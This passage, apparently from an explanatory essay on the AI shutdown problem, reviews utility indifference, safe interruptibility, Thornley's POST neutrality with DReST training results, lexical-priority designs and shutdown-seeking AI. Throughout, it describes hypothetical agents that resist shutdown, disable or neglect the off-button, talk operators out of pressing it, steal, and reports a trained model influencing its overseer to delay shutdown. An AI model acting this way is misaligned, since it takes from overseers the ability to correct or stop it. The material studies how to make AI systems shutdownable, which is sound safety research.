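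Thorstad also answers a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations that training didn't cover. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that makes it perform perfectly in the situations it met in training. Suppose it then faces a new situation where it can shut down or move to one of nine other states and stay there. If each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest reward, the chance that shutdown does is only one in ten. An agent that gives enough weight to the future will therefore usually avoid shutdown, and more states make this more likely.

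In reply, he imagines a person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. They know not to steal it, and being able to use it to scare children as well would barely change how likely they are to walk away. AI models also learn general ideas such as theft and apply them to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Krakovna and Kramar built on: what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is weak evidence of what it will do with the values it has. These objections are convincing against the assumption that every reward function is equally likely, but they don't affect the example of 7 against 9, which needs only one agent with the wrong values.

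### An agent that gives people no weight

Thorstad accepts that his replies don't apply to an agent unconcerned with people, but says that anyone who assumes such an agent has to defend the assumption. The gardener is such an agent, because its utility function counts only strawberries removed from their plants. A catastrophe that kills everyone after the picking is over doesn't change its score. Some agents would need people as customers or to operate machinery, but that would protect people only until the agent could replace them.

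A request to stop would halt the agent in Thorstad's model, but it gives this gardener a stronger reason to interfere. The gardener may conclude from the request that its plan will kill people, but their deaths don't change the value of finishing, which is still 10 in the example. It also learns that someone is more likely to press the button. If the chance of a press rises from 30% to 90%, leaving the button alone is worth only 1 point, while disabling it is still worth 9. The gardener now gains 8 points by disabling the button, up from 2 before the request.

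Giving people's requests a little weight may not be enough. If the agent loses 5 points for disobeying a request, disabling the button is worth 4 points, which is still better than the 1 point it expects from leaving the button alone. The penalty would have to be more than 8 points to change its choice, or more than 89 if finishing were worth 100. Thornley worries that an aversion strong enough in training could be too weak when the agent has more to gain.

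The dog example also leaves out the possibility that the dog avoids being asked. A dog that wants to eat something, and knows it will drop it if its owner asks, can eat it behind a bush. Thorstad's version of the problem also requires an agent not to prevent shutdown requests, and an agent that merely prefers obeying to disobeying has a reason to prevent them. An agent that stops because it learns of a danger is safer in this respect, because it wants to hear about the danger.

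Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show how common agents like the gardener will be. The behaviour of current language models is some evidence that their successors will give people at least some weight, and an AI with a badly mistaken objective could still respect a request to stop. His replies are good reasons to think that designers will need a safe mode less often. But designers want one in case the main objective favours a catastrophe, perhaps because it gives people no weight, and his replies don't show how to make a safe mode work for an agent like the gardener.

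### A switch outside the machine

Designers could put the switch outside the machine, where the agent's software can't disable it. This would make interference harder and might be enough to control a less capable system. But someone would still have to decide to use the switch in time, and much of the information they needed might come from the agent or pass through systems it could influence. In the example, the agent leaves the button alone only if it would lose at least 3 points by interfering, and a persuasive agent might be able to talk its operators out of pressing the button while losing far fewer points than that.

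## Removing the agent's preference about being shut down

The agent in the earlier example gained 2 points by disabling its button because finishing was worth 10 to it and shutdown was worth nothing. Designers could try to remove that difference instead of protecting the button. If a press neither helps nor harms the agent by its own standards, it has no reason to talk its operators out of pressing, however persuasive it is. Researchers have tried two main ways of building such an agent. One, called utility indifference, gives the agent extra utility equal to what it loses by stopping. The other is to train an agent that doesn't rank running longer against shutting down sooner at all.

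### Compensation for stopping

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues later wrote a version of it as a formula. In their model the agent takes a first action, a. It then observes whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and takes a final action. A normal utility function, U_N, scores how well the agent achieves its ordinary objective. A shutdown utility function, U_S, scores how well it shuts down. The agent maximises U_N if nobody has pressed the button, and U_S + f(a) if somebody has. The term f(a) is the compensation:

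f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

For each first action it could take, the agent calculates the normal utility it expects if nobody presses the button and subtracts the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does.

Suppose carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2. The compensation is 8, so a press leaves the agent with 2 + 8 = 10, the same as no press. If the chance of a press is 30%, the agent expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 from leaving the button alone. It could instead give up 1 point to cut that chance to 1%. Carrying on would then be worth 9 and the compensation would fall to 7, so it would expect 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × (2 + 7) = 9, which is 1 point less than if it had left the button alone. Giving up a point to make a press more likely would leave it worse off in the same way.

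The agent shuts down after the button is pressed. Its first action has already fixed the compensation, so it can now raise its score only by increasing U_S.

### Why the agent lets the button decay

The compensation also removes any reason for the agent to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Suppose upkeep lowers the agent's score by 0.1 points, and without it, pressing the shutdown button would leave the agent's heavy machinery running out of control, which U_S scores at −50. The agent would still skip the upkeep, because the compensation would offset the −50.

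| Agent's choice | Normal utility if not pressed | Shutdown utility if pressed | Compensation | What the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for upkeep | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Skip upkeep | 10 | −50 | 60 | 10 |

The agent skips the upkeep because every point of damage to the shutdown raises the compensation by a point, which cancels the loss. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however little the agent would give up to do the upkeep and however bad the result of neglecting it. For the same reason, the agent won't keep its subagents stoppable, and the design fails the requirement of persistence.

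*Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with finding the same flaw in Armstrong's original proposal. The compensation contains U_S with a minus sign, and the article's moral is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Armstrong wrote another version for the conference where Soares and colleagues presented theirs. They say his version avoids the decay but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles.

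### Treating the button as a source of luck

Before anyone presses the button, the compensated agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that such an agent will make long-term investments even when it will very likely be shut down before they pay off. For example, an investment that costs 1 point now and returns 3 later, with a 95% chance of shutdown in between, loses 0.85 points on average, but the agent counts it as a gain of 2.

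The same calculation explains the arm that presses the button whenever a coin lands tails. The agent considers only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and the arm ensures that in those cases the coin landed heads, which is the result the agent wants. Soares and colleagues add that the incentive also works in reverse. If the agent realises that people would shut it down after some event that U_N scores very highly, it has a reason to change those people so that they no longer would.

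One attempted repair gives the two utility functions fixed weights, whatever the real chance of a press:

0.75 × E[U_N | not pressed, a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | pressed, a]

The agent can't change the weights, but it can still gain by choosing when the button is pressed. Arbital gives the example of a lottery ticket that costs 1 point and has one chance in 10,000 of winning 1,000 points. The agent buys the ticket and commits to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The ticket has therefore won in every case where the button isn't pressed, so the agent counts a gain of 999 points with a weight of 0.75. In reality, it will almost certainly lose the point and shut itself down.

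Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, two AI researchers, considered having the agent use the true probability that the button is pressed, while treating that probability as fixed. An example on Arbital shows how the agent can then keep switching between two commitments. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, and the chance of a press is 10%. If the agent commits to pressing the button only if the asteroid hits, it can calculate as though the chance of impact were 10%. But this commitment makes a press 99% likely. Once the agent corrects the figure, the opposite commitment looks best, because pressing only if the asteroid misses seems to cut the chance of impact to 1%. That commitment makes a press 1% likely, so the agent returns to the first one.

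The proposal was to treat a press of the shutdown button as an outside intervention that gives the agent no information about other events, such as asteroid strikes or lottery results. The agent would then have no reason to make the press depend on those events. Arbital's entry records a suspicion that an agent reasoning this way would misjudge the real world, where button presses are correlated with other events.

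### Later versions

Koen Holtman has proposed a similar agent. According to Thornley, Armstrong's and Holtman's agents both behave as if they were certain that nobody would shut them down, so they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues exempt Armstrong's later version from the criticism about incentives. Thornley adds that both proposals specify a utility function but no method for getting a trained system to adopt it.

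*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that R. J. Hudson proposed in 2025. The method changes the agent's training environment so that the agent learns to act as if it could refuse a shutdown request at no cost, but also learns to accept any request people make. Because the agent acts as if it could always refuse, it has no reason to stop people from requesting a shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues count the method as one of only three proposals for shutdownable agents that have experimental support.

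### Learners that ignore interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 work on safe interruptibility, another of the three, studies a narrower problem. People sometimes take control of a learning agent for a few steps, and the agent must not learn to avoid the places where this happens. According to Arbital's summary, whether it learns to avoid them depends on how it learns the value of a situation.

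Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, values a situation by the best action available there. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the agent actually takes. In simplified form, with γ as a discount on later rewards and Q as the learned value of taking an action in a situation, the two methods move their estimates towards these targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

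Sarsa: reward + γ × (Q of the next action actually taken)

A hypothetical delivery robot earns 10 for crossing a yard and 8 for taking a longer route. Engineers stop it on half of its trips across the yard, and it earns nothing on those trips. A robot trained with Sarsa learns that crossing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so it takes the longer route and avoids the engineers. A robot trained with Q-learning still values crossing at 10, because its estimate uses the value of the best action in the yard, which is to keep going. It therefore keeps crossing and being stopped, and earns an average of 5 per trip when it could have earned 8.

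Designers can easily repair Sarsa by updating the robot's estimates after an interruption as if it had carried on with its best action. The results show that a learner needn't learn to avoid its engineers, but they cover only agents that can't examine or modify themselves. A superintelligence could work out from its general knowledge that people stop robots in the yard, and the results don't establish whether it would keep the engineers' controls working.

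### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own proposal uses preferential gaps instead of adjusting utilities. The person who still couldn't choose between two jobs after one salary rose by £50 had such a gap. Thornley's own example is ice cream. Someone may prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. If this person were indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

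No utility function can describe someone who prefers mint with chips to plain mint but has no preference between pistachio and either one. Pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, but mint with chips would need a higher number than plain mint. Thornley sees this as a limitation of utility functions, since people often have such preferences. In this proposal, an agent prefers one option if it would always choose it over the other, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

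Thornley wants to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories with the same length, but none between trajectories with different lengths. If it cares about paperclips, it prefers making 5 and then 4 before shutdown to making 5 and then 3. But it has no preference between making 5 and then shutting down, and making 5, then 4, then shutting down, even if the 4 is raised to a million. Thornley's own lack of preference between pistachio and mint ice cream is easier to change, since he would choose pistachio if someone put raisins in the mint.

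### From gaps to neutrality

A POST agent chooses at random between lives of different lengths, but Thornley argues that this doesn't mean it would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. In his view, a competent agent in the real world never faces a choice between lives of known, different lengths, because every length remains possible whether it resists shutdown or allows it. The agent therefore gives every length some probability under either option. If it gave a length a probability of exactly zero, no evidence could ever change its mind.

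His argument that the agent will allow shutdown runs as follows:

1. A POST agent has no preference between a sure life of one length and a sure life of another.
2. A competent agent that has no preference between several outcomes won't pay to change their odds. If a wheel decides which free ice cream you get, and you have no preference between any of the flavours on it, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.
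3. So the agent won't pay to change the odds of an early or late shutdown. Thornley calls this property neutrality.
4. Resisting shutdown nearly always costs something, because it takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could spend on its goals.
5. The agent therefore allows shutdown.

The table shows his example of an agent that cares only about paperclips.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
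|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each time shutdown could occur. Allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent allows it.

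A neutral agent won't give up even a thousandth of a paperclip to interfere with shutdown, whereas a fixed reward for shutdown had to be set more precisely the less the agent had to give up to interfere. The argument also works when the agent has the wrong goal. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align the agent and to train it to dislike resisting shutdown.

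Neutrality alone doesn't settle every choice. An agent might choose between earning its user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. The first is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it comes late. With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger rule called Neutrality+. For each possible length, the agent works out the expected utility of an option given that length. It then adds up the results without multiplying them by the probability of each length:

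score(X) = Σ u(X | length)

In the example, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It acts as you might if you were sure you couldn't change your chance of dying at each moment. You would still save for the future, but you wouldn't pay for protection.

Developers can give some lengths of time before shutdown more weight than others, as if they were more likely. The agent then treats investments more sensibly than it would under utility indifference, because early shutdowns can still count. But the weights are part of the agent's preferences, so they don't change with its beliefs. If the operators announced that they would almost certainly switch it off tomorrow, it would keep investing as before.

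Neutrality+ may also help with upkeep. In the earlier example, doing the upkeep gave 9.9 if nobody pressed the button and 2 if somebody did, while skipping it gave 10 and −50. If both cases count equally, the totals are 11.9 for doing the upkeep and −40 for skipping it, so the agent does it. Utility indifference cancels the 50-point loss, whereas Neutrality+ counts it. However, this works only if the agent values a clean shutdown when the signal comes. An agent that cares only about paperclips wouldn't do the upkeep, because that would mean giving something up to change when it stops.

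### Training agents to be neutral

Developers can't produce a POST agent by rewarding it for achieving its goal in the usual way, because that teaches it to choose the same best option every time. Thornley and four colleagues designed a different reward, called DReST, and first tested it on simple agents in a single gridworld, a small board that agents cross one square at a time. Cullen and colleagues extended the test to many boards and to a language model.

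In one of their boards, the agent has two steps before shutdown. It can use them to reach a coin worth 2, or it can step on a button that delays shutdown by one step, which gives it time to reach a coin worth 4. The agent plays the same board many times in a row. In run number i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and there have been two earlier runs, both long, the reward for a third long run is multiplied by 0.9, while the reward for a short run is multiplied by about 1.11. After 31 long runs in a row, the multipliers would be about 0.2 for another long run and 5.1 for a short one.

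This encourages the agent to vary the length. The designers prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random. Because the reward is divided by m, the coin worth 4 in a long run earns no more than the coin worth 2 in a short one. Thornley and his four colleagues proved that any policy that maximizes expected reward over a series of runs picks each length equally often and collects as much as possible in each.

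Cullen and colleagues scored agents on two measures. Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly it chooses between lengths:

neutrality = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.

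They trained agents on 976 boards with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 boards with new designs. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the task with five answer choices.

| System | Reward | Usefulness on new tasks | Neutrality on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
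| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0 |
| Language model | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary PPO agent on new boards, which was surprising because the PPO agent had scored higher on the training boards (0.947 against 0.886). Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random stopped the DReST agents from memorising the training boards.

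In 1,000 test questions, the language model with the ordinary reward always pressed the button to delay shutdown and took the larger coin. The DReST model did this 436 times. The other 564 times, it left the button alone and took the smaller coin. It produced confident reasons for both choices, writing in one answer that pressing the button would bring no immediate advantage and in another that pressing it was a faster path to the more valuable coin.

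These results show that the reward makes the systems choose randomly between lengths on tasks they haven't seen, but not that the systems will allow shutdown, which depends on the later steps of Thornley's argument. Cullen and colleagues ran one test of this, telling the language model that a human overseer would shut it down, probably early, and offering it a chance to influence the timing. In their sample prompt, the model would collect 21 coins after an early shutdown or 46 after a late one if it left the overseer alone. Using its influence would cut those amounts to 8 and 30 but make a late shutdown much more likely, raising its expected total from 23.5 to 24.5 coins.

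A neutral agent should leave the overseer alone every time, because it collects more reward that way no matter when shutdown comes. The model with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer in 91% of 100 prompts, and the DReST model did so in 47%. That is a large reduction, but a model choosing at random between the two answers would also influence the overseer about half the time. The DReST model may have learned to choose at random when a question mentions shutdown, without learning to refuse to give up reward to delay it. The model was small and had trained only on choices whose results were certain, and Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of neutrality under uncertainty to future work.

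### What a neutral agent might still do

Thornley accepts that neutral agents will sometimes prevent a shutdown. A neutral agent that cares only about paperclips might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the best site. He recommends several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

An agent might also treat its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose it thinks that surviving after resisting shutdown would show it was powerful enough to make 10 more paperclips instead of 2. Resisting would then lead to a better outcome if shutdown came late and a worse one if it came early, so neutrality wouldn't rule out resistance. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

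The problem of the arm and the coin returns in a milder form. In his example, an agent sees the result of a coin toss at the first step and earns $1 at each of the first two steps regardless. It can earn another $3 at the third step only if it won the toss, but people will probably shut it down before then if it did. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only after a win. If shutdown comes early, the agent has $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown comes late, the robot raises its expected total from $2.50 to $3.33, because a larger share of late shutdowns then follow a win. A neutral agent builds the robot if doing so costs nothing. If early and late shutdowns count equally under Neutrality+, the agent would give up as much as 41 cents of its first dollar for the robot.

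Thornley thinks this will rarely matter in practice. The agent has to bind itself before it knows how the coin lands, because afterwards it would no longer give anything up to resist. It would also choose the way of binding itself that required the least sacrifice, and he expects people to notice, since it wouldn't sacrifice more to hide what it was doing. This is reasonable for an agent at roughly human level. But the way that required the least sacrifice from a superintelligence might be one that people couldn't detect, even though the superintelligence had made no effort to conceal it.

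Neutral agents can also be reckless. Thornley describes an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. Working gives it a 99% chance of still running, and stealing gives it a 1% chance. A neutral agent steals because stealing earns more whether shutdown comes early ($2 rather than $1) or late ($102 rather than $101). Stealing earns the user $3 on average, while working would earn $100.

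He replies that people can shut this agent down, retrain it to dislike stealing, and do the same for every other bad habit they find. Developers would have to get only POST right on the first attempt and could correct the rest later. But this assumes that people survive each mistake. A neutral version of the gardener would burn the strawberry plants and then let people turn it off. Its willingness to be turned off wouldn't help if its plan had already done irreversible harm.

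A neutral robot's behavior depends partly on how its designers define shutdown. If the robot didn't care at all how long it lasted, it might walk in front of cars. Thornley avoids this by defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal. Being hit by a car then isn't shutdown, so the robot has a reason to wait for a gap in the traffic. But cutting the robot's power without sending the signal isn't shutdown either, so the robot may have a reason to prevent it. The operators would need to make sure that every way of stopping the robot counted as the signal.

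### Whether the gaps would last

Some critics think a clever agent would fill in the gaps in its own preferences because other agents could exploit them. Suppose you have mint ice cream with chocolate chips, and someone offers to swap it for pistachio. You have no preference between the two, so you might agree. They then offer plain mint for the pistachio, and you might agree again for the same reason. You now have something you like less than what you started with, and you would pay to get the chips back.

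Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it. For example, it could resolve never to accept plain mint after giving up mint with chips. Some philosophers call this irrational because it lets past events affect present choices. Thornley says that doesn't matter to an engineer, who only needs an agent that can stick to its plan. Such an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences without ending up worse off, which removes one motive for filling them, but a superintelligence free to rewrite itself might have other motives.

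Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents break a standard principle of decision theory called Independence, which says that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't reverse your preference between them. This exposes them to some series of losing trades, and an agent that changed its preferences to avoid those trades might start resisting shutdown. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult, take significant resources and be easy to notice. That is less reassuring for a system much more capable than its overseers.

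The agent might also build subagents that aren't neutral. Thornley points out that the easiest way for an agent to make another is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. To build a different kind of agent, it would have to work out how to make that agent do what it wanted. This protects against subagents built for convenience, at least until the system understands mind design better than its makers did.

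Developers also have to instil POST firmly enough to begin with. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this might be as hard as aligning the agent with human preferences, in which case POST would be a poor backup. Thornley expects it to be easier for two reasons. A training program can measure exactly how long a run lasted, but can only estimate whether the agent did what people wanted. POST is also a simple condition, and simple conditions seem more likely to carry over to new situations. The experiments somewhat support the second reason, but the new situations in them were different boards and larger coins.

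### The cost in performance

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents worse at their work, and calls the loss a safety tax. On the board described above, an ordinary agent always delays shutdown and collects 4. A perfectly neutral agent delays it half the time and collects 3 on average. Both get the highest possible score for usefulness, because the measure compares each run only with other runs of the same length. If the larger coin were worth 400, the ordinary agent would collect 400 and the neutral agent would average 201. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit.

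He compares the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay tax because they would rather keep the money whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. The neutral agent similarly does its best for each possible length of its life and ignores its power to change that length.

Thornley had answered a similar comparison in advance, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Whether or not your windscreen gets smashed, you would rather not have paid. Paying still makes sense because it makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, and you would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than save the money and have a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

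This reply defends the agent's reasoning, but Thorstad's complaint about performance still holds, because the agent's owners would rather have 400 coins than 2. Cullen and colleagues agree that expected coins would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness. They chose the other measure because an agent that always picked the longer run would violate POST and might resist shutdown. They plan to test whether neutral agents also do well when measured by expected coins.

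Training can also take more computation, since the agent has to repeat each task many times. Cullen and colleagues used 32 runs per task. Their gridworld agents learned to be useful about as quickly as ordinary ones, but their language model took significantly longer to reach its highest score.

How much performance an owner would lose depends on who decides how long the agent runs. If people decide, they can give it more time whenever the work requires it, so they lose little performance if the agent doesn't care how long it runs. They lose much more if the agent has to act to keep itself running, for example by staying within the law so that nobody has cause to switch it off.

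## Ranking the fallback above the main objective

A neutral agent allows shutdown because it has no preference about how long it runs. Designers could instead make the agent rank its fallback above every other goal. The fallback would then literally override the main objective, because the agent would satisfy the fallback first and pursue the main objective only with whatever choices remain.

### Strict priority and large weights

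A dictionary orders words by their first letter and looks at the second letter only when the first ones match. An agent with strict priority, also called lexical priority, compares its options in the same way. Let F be how well an option satisfies the fallback and M how well it serves the main objective. The agent prefers X to Y if

F(X) > F(Y), or F(X) = F(Y) and M(X) > M(Y).

No gain in M can make up for a loss in F, however small. The alternative is to add the two together, with a large weight W on the fallback:

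score = W × F + M

Here W is the number of points of work that one point of obedience is worth. If obeying a shutdown instruction scores 1, disobeying scores 0 and W is 100, the agent obeys unless disobeying would gain it more than 100 points of work.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, explain why no fixed weight is safe. The weight has to exceed everything a robot could gain by disobeying, and that total grows with the number of tasks it has left. If each task is worth 10 points, a weight of 100 is enough for nine tasks but not for eleven. An infinite weight fails because, while the robot obeys, a good way of doing its job scores ∞ + 5 and a poor way scores ∞ + 3. Both are infinite, so the robot can't tell them apart. Strict priority avoids both problems because it keeps the two scores separate.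 "Non-Archimedean" in the title describes this separation, in which no number of small gains adds up to a large one.

Benavoli and colleagues' robot must not block a shutdown that a person has asked for, or cause one that nobody has asked for. Its preferences about tasks must also be independent of its preferences about shutdown. They prove that it can meet all these conditions only if the value it puts on shutting down depends on what the person has told it. Training could easily miss this, because if the examples of people's choices leave out the instruction, the robot learns to prefer whichever of running and stopping people chose more often. They therefore think designers should build in the top level by hand and let the robot learn only its preferences about tasks. They leave open how to do this in a real system, and don't claim to have a definitive solution.

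The model also leaves out time, since the person has already given the instruction when the robot chooses. Over a longer period, a robot might expect the maximum score on its top-ranked objective whether it kept running with permission or stopped when told. Its main objective would then break the tie, giving it the usual reason to prevent anyone from telling it to stop.

### When a tiny improvement outranks all the work

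Designers could rank something broader first, such as the probability that a shutdown would work if people wanted one. The agent would then score worse on its top-ranked goal if it hid the shutdown button or misled its operators.

Suppose this probability is 0.999999, so the chance of failure is one in a million. The agent can spend the next year on useful work or on extra protection for the button, which would reduce the chance of failure to one in ten million. Under strict priority, the agent protects the button, even if the useful work is curing cancer. A year later it could probably find another precaution that would reduce the chance further, and that would also come before the cure.

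An agent with a finite weight would make the same improvement only if it didn't have to give up too much work:

| Weight on a working shutdown | Most work the agent would give up |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0009 points |
| 1 million | 0.9 points |
| 1 billion | 900 points |
| Strict priority | Any amount |

Strict priority works for ordering words in a dictionary because many words share a first letter. But probabilities can differ by any amount, so two plans will almost never tie exactly, and the agent will almost never use its main objective to choose between them.

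The precautions could also be drastic. People are the most likely cause of a broken button, since they might cut a cable or close the building to save money. The agent could lock them out of the site, or lock a few of them in so that somebody is always there to press it. Soares and colleagues predicted a mild form of this, an agent that uses resources to check that it can still shut down. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found that agents with his safety layer acquire an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. Some incentive of this kind is necessary for persistence, but strict priority puts no limit on it.

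Benavoli and colleagues see a similar difficulty with ranking "do not kill" first. Every car journey carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that took the rule literally would refuse to drive out for coffee. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to rank first because its meaning is fairly clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. That is true of an instruction, which the robot either obeys or doesn't, but it doesn't help when the top level is a probability.

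A threshold might let the agent pursue its main objective, since it could treat every probability above 0.999999 that the button works as equally good. But if the probability was 0.9999999, the agent could remove safeguards for a trivial gain until the probability fell to the threshold. If its estimate slipped to 0.9999989, it would stop all other work to fix the button. Designers would also be relying on the agent to estimate a one-in-a-million risk correctly.

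### Five goals in order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent with five separate scores, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. Deference: 1 if the agent waits for a person's approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for any change in the probability that the off-switch works.
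3. Truthfulness: 1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals, which is meant to discourage irreversible actions.
5. Task reward, which can't go above B or below −B.

The agent multiplies the scores by weights α₁ to α₅ and adds them up. Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, but the weights are finite, and the design works by keeping large enough gaps between them. Acting without approval loses the agent 2α₁, because its deference score falls from 1 to −1. The most it could gain in return is 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on impact and 2Bα₅ on the task. The weights must therefore satisfy

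2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅.

If B is 10 and the last three weights are 60, 50 and 1, α₁ must be more than 95. If B is 1,000, α₁ must be more than 1,085. If the task reward had no limit, no value of α₁ would be large enough.

This agent wouldn't surround its button with guards, because it loses points for making the button either more or less reliable. It would also lose points for repairing a broken button, which Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to do.

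Nayebi proves that in a single round, this agent's best policy is to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and keep its impact low, and then do the task as well as it can. If there are errors in the agent's learned scores or its planning, its chance of breaking a rule is at most proportional to the size of those errors.

The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. It requires each of three safety margins to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, where γ is the discount on rewards one round later. One of the margins can't be larger than α₄, and the sum is more than 4α₄ because α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights. So the condition implies

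α₄ > 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ),

which is possible only if γ is less than 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Such an agent would be useless for long projects. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but that can't rescue this theorem, because larger weights raise both sides of the condition.

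The bound on failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. With γ below 1/9, this factor is more than 400 million after ten rounds, so the bound is informative only if the agent has learned its scores almost perfectly. An agent outside these limits might still behave well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Nayebi's agent passes the same five scores on to every agent it creates, so that they persist. If an attacker alters one of these agents, no general method can determine whether it will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that does something catastrophic if a certain computer program eventually stops, and otherwise does nothing. A perfect safety checker could then tell whether any given program stops, which has been proven impossible. But checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible.

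The remaining problem is to measure honesty, impact and the rest accurately, which Nayebi describes as ordinary machine learning. Current measures work for fragments of text or conversations of about 4,000 tokens, but agents that use tools for hours would need better training data.

### Making shutdown the goal

In the earlier shutdown button example, an agent that valued shutdown too highly gave up points to get itself shut down. Some researchers think designers could use this fault as a safety feature by ranking shutdown above all the agent's other goals.

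Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed how simple the change could be in theory. They studied idealised agents that maximise reward, and defined death as no longer receiving observations or taking actions. A dead agent gets no more reward, so death is worth 0. If the agent expects three more steps with a reward of 0.6 each, staying alive is worth 1.8 and it avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −1.2 and it seeks death. This result surprised them because subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does.

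The designers could still direct such an agent's work when it had no way to die, because it would prefer a reward of −0.4 to −0.9. The proof assumes an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Martin and colleagues caution that no computer could run the idealised agents they study, so real agents might behave differently.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them once the AI had done enough useful work. Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. Developers could define it as the AI's use of computing power falling below some level, and reward the AI in training whenever it pressed a shutdown button.

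They also expect this goal to produce less of the obsessive checking described above. An AI with the goal of making at least 1,000 paperclips might make a million, be 99.999% sure it had succeeded, and still carry on to reduce the remaining doubt. An AI that has shut down can't do anything more. An AI also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because it must still be running to think about the question.

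Shutdown can then act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. If people worry that the AI will learn to hack, they can keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. An AI that learns to hack will open the safe and turn itself off before it hacks anything else. If people worry that it will get onto the internet, they can put the shutdown procedure on a website.

People can set a tripwire of this kind by listing the abilities an AI would need to carry out a catastrophic plan, without having to define such a plan. The tripwire therefore misses catastrophes that need no new ability. If people had already given the gardener a flamethrower, it could burn the strawberry plants without setting off any tripwire.

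### Two sandboxes and a button

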